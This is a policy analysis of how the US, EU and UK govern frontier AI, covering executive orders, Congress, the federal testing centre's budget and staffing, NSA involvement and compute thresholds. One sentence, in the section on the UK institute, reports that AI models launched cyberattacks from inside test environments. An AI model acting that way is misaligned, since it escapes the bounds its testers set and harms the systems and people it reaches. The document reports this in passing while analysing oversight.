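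An executive order can impose a duty quickly. Under Biden's order, developers had to begin reporting to the government within about six months of his announcement that he was working on it. He could impose this duty because he had the Defense Production Act to draw on, although some lawyers doubted that the act authorized it. The duty lasted less than a year.

The June order's results are harder to date. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not say when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders can confirm that the agencies met their deadline for producing the document, but not how soon anyone tested a model under it.

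Bills that demand little can also advance quickly. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill that would direct the federal standards institute to write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data for AI training. Committee approval is only an early step toward becoming law.

### When Congress hurries

Congress can also pass a demanding law quickly once enough members agree on it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act changes several major environmental laws to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Senators unveiled it in September 2026, and the Senate passed it on 19 November. The House approved the same text, nearly 500 pages long, by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and sent it to President Trump, who had said he would sign it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

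The Senate permitting package took less than three months, as quick as China's interim measures, but senators had negotiated for a long time before they published the text. Jim McGovern, a Democrat, complained that the House then skipped its usual hearings and committee revisions (Neenan 2026, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act instead published an unfinished draft and invited comments. This makes their bill look slower in the table, but it let state legislators and safety groups object before the text was settled.

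After the election, Representative Greg Casar urged fellow Democrats to wait for a better permitting bill, since their party would control both chambers in January. HPPR reports that 46 Democrats still voted for the current one. Lori Trahan might also get a stronger FRONTIER Act by waiting for the new Congress, but that would take at least another few months.

### Bills that failed and orders nobody issued

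The table lists mostly successes, so it makes lawmaking look faster than it is. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models in September 2023. More than three years later, or almost ten doublings at the current pace, Congress has not passed a law on building frontier models.

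States enact more bills, but most of their bills fail too. Broadband Breakfast reports that the technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, were enacted. Many of these bills have nothing to do with frontier developers, so we can't use the count to estimate the odds of passing another bill like SB 53. Timing only enacted laws also leaves out bills like Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill in Utah. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 and plans to try again in the coming session. If it passes then, measuring from the second bill would leave out the time spent on the first attempt.

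An adopted law may be replaced before anyone has to comply with it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, before any of the three frontier-model laws, and later postponed its start to June 2026. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast, so companies never had to comply with the original.

Failed executive orders are harder to count than failed bills. A bill that dies in committee leaves a public text and a date of introduction, but a president can abandon a draft without telling anyone it existed. The public knows about the cancelled signing in May only because the White House had already planned a ceremony and someone had leaked the text. Without a count of abandoned drafts, no one can calculate a success rate for orders to compare with the 12% for state bills.

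## Who has the technical expertise

People who favour executive action often argue that officials know more than legislators. Posner and Vermeule say this about modern government in general. Whether it is true for frontier AI depends on the kind of knowledge meant.

Technical skill is the ability to design a test and interpret the result. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, says in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A model's performance also depends on the software around it, according to the think tank IFP, so testers have to try many set-ups to learn what the model can do at its best. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it really solved the problem.

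Access to unreleased models is a separate matter. Skilled testers who lack it can examine a model only when everyone else can.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable isn't a technical matter. Suppose testers find that a new model from the fictional developer Pinecrest gets an untrained person past a difficult step in making a pathogen in 3% of attempts. Measuring that rate takes skill and access, but deciding whether Pinecrest may release the model means weighing its benefits against a risk to people who never agreed to it, and a virologist is no more entitled to decide that than a legislator.

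Epstein and O'Halloran's model of delegation can show how much the agency's knowledge matters. In the simplified version, the agency knows the uncertain fact ω exactly. If the agency can only estimate ω, with a remaining variance of v, the legislature's expected loss from delegating rises from a² to a² + v. With the earlier figures of σ² = 9 and a = 2, delegation is worthwhile only if v is below 5. An agency that removed a third of the uncertainty would leave v at 6, for an expected loss of 10. The legislature would do better to write the details itself, for an expected loss of 9.

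### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

The main federal team for testing frontier models works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO* reported that its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026, but its main work changed little after the first renaming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

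The centre has skilled staff and access to developers' models. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. All five major American developers have agreed to let the centre test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which matters because refusals of dangerous requests can mask the extent of a model's knowledge.

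The centre has little money for this work. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. In May, IFP estimated that the centre would need $26 million a year for a minimal programme and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but wrote the request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

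Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. FedScoop attributes the figure of nearly $100 million a year to Representative Jay Obernolte, whereas Steidler says Kratsios agreed to it. Obernolte's own bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, H.R. 9363, provides only $20 million. Transformer explains that House rules kept the committee from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling.

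### Why experts don't join, or don't stay

More money would help the centre compete for staff, but low pay is only one obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also cites burdensome hiring procedures and the low prestige of government jobs. The institute is close to the Trump administration, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* criticizes hiring rules in much the same way.

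Borrowing experts is difficult too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined the legal routes for bringing outsiders into government during an AI emergency. One of the most promising routes lets agencies share the cost of a borrowed employee, but it excludes people from for-profit companies, which employ much of the relevant talent. Another lets agencies appoint private-sector experts as consultants, but those consultants may not do work that regular employees already do.

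The centre's treatment of its directors is unlikely to have helped recruitment. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, who moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who runs NIST, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

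In December 2025, the centre was inviting experts to apply for jobs and guest research posts, as NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows. By the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six technical teams, all "not hiring at this time". The teams covered subjects such as cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents.

### Officials who know but don't decide

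An expert agency improves policy only if the people in charge listen to it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export-control letter took it offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The main participants were political advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders, who mostly disagreed about how to treat the company and the industry.

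The administration also told the centre in June to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the White House. Citing the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, he argued that published evaluations help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. The ban does not seem to have been complete, because NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first reports of the ban. Outsiders now have the least information about American developers' models.

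In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could solve the problem Transformer described, since experts who work near the president's advisers are harder to ignore. However, critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Such changes would be hard to detect if the findings stayed secret.

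### The National Security Agency

Executive Order 14409 gives the leading technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision on which models are covered.

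The NSA is a sensible choice for judging whether a model can break into computers. It has studied computer intrusion for decades, and it can compare the model's methods with classified information about real attacks. The Commerce centre's mandate also covers biological and chemical weapons, which the cyber benchmark leaves out.

It is unclear how many unreleased models the NSA has seen. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), nor did he confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). There is therefore better public evidence that the Commerce centre has access to unreleased models, despite its tiny budget.

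In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that secrecy will increase the NSA's influence. Once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and nobody without a security clearance can check whether they are right. Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved so that Congress can still correct mistakes. He also thinks independent testing organisations now have the greatest concentration of expertise outside the developers, which casts doubt on any claim that the executive has a monopoly on it.

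### What Congress can find out

A few members of Congress know the subject well. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu studied computer science. Most of their colleagues depend on staff, and in 1995 the House cut its committee staff by about a third. Committee aides usually cover several subjects, and companies or lobbying firms can offer them much higher salaries.

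Congress also has research agencies, including the Congressional Research Service, which employs about 600 people to answer legislators' questions and explain policy. Its guide to the June order, for example, lists each agency's tasks and deadlines, which would help a member prepare for a hearing. But the service doesn't test models, so it can't tell that member whether a new model is dangerous.

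The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The GAO can demand records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. It could therefore investigate what happened to the Commerce centre's unpublished evaluations, but it has no general right to demand a private developer's test results.

Congress once had a more specialised body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, who had studied classified executive-branch research on missile defence in space. Carter thought the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to build policy on. The Pentagon wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported Carter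 and the office stood by it. A legislature can evidently employ people able to challenge the executive on a secret and highly technical subject.

The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995 to save money. At the time, the office cost about $22 million a year. That is a little over $45 million in today's prices, more than four times what Congress now appropriates for the Commerce centre. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

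People also disagree about whether Congress needs a permanent AI committee. The House had a temporary AI task force in 2024, led by Obernolte and Lieu, but AI bills still go to several committees. A single committee would let the same members and staff build experience. However, existing committees would lose some authority, and they already know subjects that an AI committee would have to learn, such as copyright or export controls. Companies would also find it easier to focus their lobbying on one small group. A new committee would add little expertise unless it came with more technical staff.

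Congress's main advantage is its committees' power to issue subpoenas. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the incoming Democratic majorities to use subpoenas and hearings to examine federal AI policy, and to ask how staff changes have affected the Commerce centre's capacity and independence. These inquiries may tell legislators a lot about past decisions, but they are a poor way to assess a model that a company plans to release next week, because companies can contest a subpoena for months and committees have nobody to test the model.

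### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than the Commerce centre. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's. The estimates are closer than they look, because Transformer counts the centre's loan as funding. Both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. The institute also has more than three times as many staff.

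The British government set up the institute in 2023 without giving it any statutory power over developers. Even so, according to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both describe weaknesses that the institute found, and neither mentions any found by the American centre. The difference in resources probably explains this, although the American centre may have found problems that the developers didn't describe. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

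Skilled testers can still have accidents. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's test environments. The institute also depends on companies to give it the access they promise. In 2024, Politico reported that several developers had not provided the early access they had agreed to a few months earlier.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy officers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model itself and appoint independent experts to examine it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue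 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an investigation. This gives the EU part-time help from academics who would not take a permanent government job. The panel does not replace a full-time testing team, because a member with a university post can't spend three weeks testing whether a model can hack a power station.

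### Everyone depends on the developers

All these bodies learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that make them. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that the federal framework mainly gives officials early notice of what is coming. IFP says that developers keep much of their knowledge secret for competitive reasons, and that briefings for policymakers tend to be infrequent and "sanitized".

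Officials may also hear about a danger from a company with its own interests. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department apparently sent its June letter after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. The warning may have been accurate, but an agency with good testers can check a competitor's claim before acting.

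The American testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the results can offer less access next time. A statute could fix this by requiring companies to give officials each covered model, with its safeguards removed, a set number of days before release. It could also cover models that companies use only internally, and penalise companies for false answers. To help officials find a model's best performance, it could require the developer to hand over the tools and instructions that produced the model's highest scores in the developer's own tests. Otherwise Pinecrest could comply by delivering the model and leaving officials to work out how to use it.

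A statute could also keep Congress better informed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The same approach would work for test results, with classified versions for members who are allowed to see them.

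Compulsory access to models would be of little use to a centre that couldn't afford enough testers. If Congress gave the Commerce centre the EU's legal powers but left its budget at $10 million, developers could send it more models than it had time to examine.

### Have staff cuts ruined executive expertise?

The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, claims that the Trump administration has gutted the agencies now responsible for AI risks. Its case is strongest for the cybersecurity agency CISA, which it describes as "in tatters". CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and it had no Senate-confirmed director between the start of Trump's term and June 2026. The White House also proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. IFP adds that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, although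 the agency is supposed to protect the country's critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

The charge is less convincing for the other agencies. The Brennan Center itself says the NSA has largely escaped deep cuts, though the agency lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Commerce centre already had little capacity under Biden, when its appropriation was also $10 million. It has suffered more from unstable leadership, the restrictions on publishing and its lack of influence.

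Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Transformer's sources confirmed in July that the Commerce centre was still testing models, and the 2027 budget request would nearly double its funding. This is fair evidence against the claim that the government has given up on expertise, but the task force was still considering how to verify companies' claims, and the centre had stopped hiring two weeks before Kupor spoke. The Brennan Center is right that the government has given CISA a job without the people to do it, but wrong to treat the whole executive as equally damaged.

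### A better branch or a better budget

The executive has an advantage in access because it already has agreements with the developers and can combine their models with classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. Developers would also be reluctant to give copies of an unreleased model to several government bodies, since each copy adds to the risk of theft. This favours one main testing laboratory, and the executive is the obvious place for it.

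Congress has a better claim than the president to decide how much risk the public should accept, at least for rules that apply to everyone. Both are elected, but Congress has to vote in public. It is also the only branch that can create and fund a legally independent testing authority, as the Brennan Center points out.

Either branch can have technical expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment had it under Congress, and the British institute has it under ministers. Both have had enough money to hire specialists and the freedom to publish conclusions that embarrassed powerful people. The Commerce centre has talented staff but lacks the money and, since June, much of the freedom to publish. Congress could protect the centre with a multi-year budget, a director whom the president could remove only for misconduct, and a duty to send every evaluation to the relevant committees. The courts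 might not accept the limit on removal, but the other two protections would still stand.

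## How rules change as the technology changes

Even a government with excellent testers will write rules that go out of date. What happens then depends on how easily someone can update the rule and how easily someone can abolish it. A rule can be easy to update but hard to abolish, or the reverse, though people often call both properties flexibility.

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was easier to abolish than to replace. It restricted exports of AI chips and the most advanced models, using a computation threshold that officials could adjust (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but before that date the new administration told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, so it didn't have to wait for a new rulemaking (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). In March 2026 the administration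 also withdrew a planned replacement. The department had called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who had seen the replacement draft told Freifeld (2026) that it also looked quite burdensome.

The table shows who has to act to change a compute threshold and who has to act to remove the duty attached to it.

| Instrument | To change the threshold | To end the duty |
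|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce secretary, after consulting four other officials | President's signature |
| US agency rule | New rulemaking | New rulemaking or, in practice, an instruction not to enforce |
| SB 53 (California) | New state law | New state law |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary, who may only raise it | Act of Congress |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | New EU law |

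### The life of Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer can't be sure that an unfinished model will fit this description, so until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

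Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so these reports let officials find out who could train a covered model before anyone started.

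The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information for studies of the defence industry. The department set out its reasoning in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment were already using AI and would need the best models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who could build such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. Critics thought this stretched a law about production into a law about AI safety. The Mercatus Center argued that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority under the act, but the order ended before a court decided the question.

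The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. By October, developers had reported their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters to it, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The White House also claimed that agencies had finished all of the more than 100 tasks due in the first year. They had hired over 250 AI specialists, written guidance on managing AI risks and begun testing unreleased models.

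The administration was assessing its own performance, but this was still a lot of work. The order had given tasks to more than 50 agencies, and The Regulatory Review's *Biden's Artificial Intelligence Legacy* reported that some scholars doubted the government had enough skilled staff to carry them out. But few of the tasks produced duties for AI companies. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, Mark MacCarthy found "slim pickings" among the order's binding requirements beyond the reports under the Defense Production Act.

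President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden measures (Federal Register, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order. Trump attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179 in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), although he had already revoked the old order on 20 January.

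The reporting duty ended when the order did, because the department had never finalised its rule requiring quarterly reports. A final rule would have remained law until the department repealed it, though officials could have stopped enforcing it, as they did with the Diffusion Rule.

Other parts survived because they had a separate legal basis or because the new administration found them useful. The testing centre continued under a new name and kept its agreements with developers. A health department rule on AI in certified medical-records software stayed in force because it rested on other statutes. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on agencies' own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers those instructions had required. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's order.

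The 10^26 figure was the most influential part of the order to outlast it. The order used it as a placeholder until the department could choose something better, but the same figure now appears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, in South Korea's decree and in the FRONTIER Act. The department could have changed the figure at any time in the order's 15 months, but in September 2024 it proposed keeping it. Officials who have the power to update a rule might not use it.

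### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

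The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this second group. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act uses it differently. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The EU's rules can therefore cover an efficient model that would escape a law based only on computation.

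The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and add benchmarks and other indicators, by delegated act. Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by three more. They granted the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless one of them opposes it, and either can withdraw it sooner.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks for a safety framework and a separate report on each model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and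 Bullock, 2026) describes these requirements as considerably more detailed than those in the American state laws. Winter advised the AI Office on the code, so he knows it well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand access to their models, and require them to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

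The EU had more trouble with the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. But the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Commission couldn't move the dates by delegated act, so the EU had to pass a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

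The Omnibus also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. When legislators reopen a statute to fix one problem, they can add or remove other provisions. Supporters of a law may therefore leave a mistake uncorrected because they fear what else would change.

### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, the total is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

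Suppose Pinecrest, the fictional developer, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so the American state laws would apply. If Pinecrest used 33 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 0.99 × 10^26 and the laws wouldn't apply, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

Legislators still like this measure, for good reasons. Pinecrest can calculate the number before it starts training, and an official can check it afterwards. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about how to train it safely. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on computation can easily stop serving its purpose. The institute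 also notes that the best models in 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A threshold of 10^26 therefore covered only models more powerful than any that anyone had studied.

### How the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued after Biden signed his order in October 2023, a developer in December 2026 would need about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model that took 10^26 operations to train when he signed it.

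The estimate is uncertain and used data from before the order. But even at the slow end of Epoch's range, a halving every 14 months, the figure would be about 1.5 × 10^25, far below the American threshold and only slightly above the EU's. A fixed threshold will gradually exempt models it was meant to cover.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too much. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to train above 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are unremarkable by then. The threshold could then cover those models while missing a smaller, more efficient one that is more dangerous.

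Developers now also use much more computation after the main training run, and the rules differ in how they count it. Much of it goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. The state laws count this later training. The EU's total also includes computation used to generate artificial training data, so a company can't leave much computation out of the total by using a large model to generate training data for a small one.

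Neither approach counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. Pinecrest could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then let it reason for an hour instead of a minute. The model might solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training total would stay the same.

### Three attempts to future-proof SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how hard it is to anticipate these changes. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have covered more efficient models, but companies would have had to guess how a future model compared with an old one.

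After companies objected, legislators dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so the rules covered only models that exceeded both the cost and computation thresholds. The final version let a state agency change the computation threshold starting in 2027, but only a new law could change the cost threshold.

Winter and Bullock argue that the cost threshold would have been obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's underlying model, not counting earlier experiments. However, its published figures imply that the run used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the computation threshold would have excluded the model whatever it cost. California's agency could have lowered the computation threshold to 10^24, but the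 cost threshold would still have exempted the model.

### Correcting the number

Suppose researchers discover in 2027 that some models trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations can help people make pathogens. Under an order like Biden's, the commerce secretary could lower its computing threshold within days. Companies would have little time to prepare, and the next president could restore the old one just as quickly.

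An agency that wanted to change its own rule would normally have to seek public comment first, which could take months or years, unless it claimed an emergency. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before new limits on chip sales to China took effect, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

A number written into a statute stays the same until legislators change it. They can hold hearings on the pathogen evidence, but they may be occupied with other business.

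Letting an agency change a rule's numerical threshold may not be enough, because the measure itself can become obsolete. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became powerful enough to qualify, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped working, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", in the institute's words.

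The same could happen to training computation if most improvements start to come from how people use a model after training. An agency allowed to lower a threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 might have no power to replace it with a test of a model's hacking ability. The institute suggests that Congress write a broad definition and expressly authorise an agency to fill in and update the technical details. Biden's order had this structure, but no statute kept it in place.

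### Devices for keeping a rule current

Legislators can include several mechanisms for updating a law. The simplest is a review clause. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state to re-examine the law's definitions every year. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must review the lists of high-risk and banned uses annually, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Reviews cost little and give critics a regular chance to raise objections. But unless the reviewer can also change the law, a review only produces a report, which legislators may ignore.

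Delegated amendment solves that problem only for the parts of a law that legislators expect to change. Winter and Bullock quote an assessment of the EU Act that praises its updating mechanisms but finds that "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". For instance, the Act regulates models rather than companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model becomes a new one with its own duties. The Commission's guidance generally treats a company as having made a new model if it modifies someone else's using more than a third of the original training computation. Guidance can reduce the uncertainty, but the Commission can't decide to regulate companies instead.

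Nathan Cortez recommended giving early rules an expiry date. This can remove a rule that has become useless, but it can also let a useful one lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had support from both parties, but it lapsed on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to pass a budget and the government shut down. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January. An AI reporting law could lapse in the same way, perhaps during an incident. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the old rule in force until they have voted on whether to end it.

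A law can also refer to standards written by an outside body. If it cites a particular edition, the rule becomes outdated like any other fixed text. If it cites whichever edition is current, specialists can update the rule without a vote, but legislators are accepting future rules they haven't read. The companies that must comply often help write these standards and may have little reason to hurry. In the EU, late standards delayed duties that legislators had already approved.

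The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) proposes another way to decide when a law should start. Under an "automatability trigger", a rule would take effect only once AI had made it cheap to obey. In its example, a law controlling exports of risky models would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated checker could tell whether a model was covered, with error rates of no more than 1% and at a cost of at most $10,000 per model.

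The proposal is a compromise between people who want rules now and people who fear acting too early. They would agree on the rule in advance without having to guess the year it should take effect. A weakness acknowledged in the proposal is that a secretary hostile to regulation could never make the finding. The proposal also rests on the assumption that models too weak to automate compliance are less dangerous. That is reasonable for risks that grow with general ability, but a specialised biological model could be dangerous long before a chatbot could complete the export paperwork for it.

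The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus had a similar trigger. The high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than a set date, even if standards were still not ready. The Parliament and member governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would postpone most restrictions on AI while governments prepare to regulate it competently, an approach they call "radical optionality". They believe that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what benefits or dangers it will bring, and that some government oversight will be necessary. They argue that governments can't wait until the danger is obvious to start preparing, because a capable regulator takes years to build.

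They would start with measures that inform officials and build their skills without restricting research, such as developer reporting, whistleblower protection, government testing, better hiring and help protecting models from theft. They also want agencies to define frontier models, so that the definition can change. They would avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so they doubt Congress would have lifted such a ban quickly if it proved to be a mistake.

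A common objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes he can't promise they won't. He and Winter tried to choose powers that are hard to abuse, and they left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an example. Their caution looked sensible two months later, when the Commerce Department sent its export-control letter to the same company.

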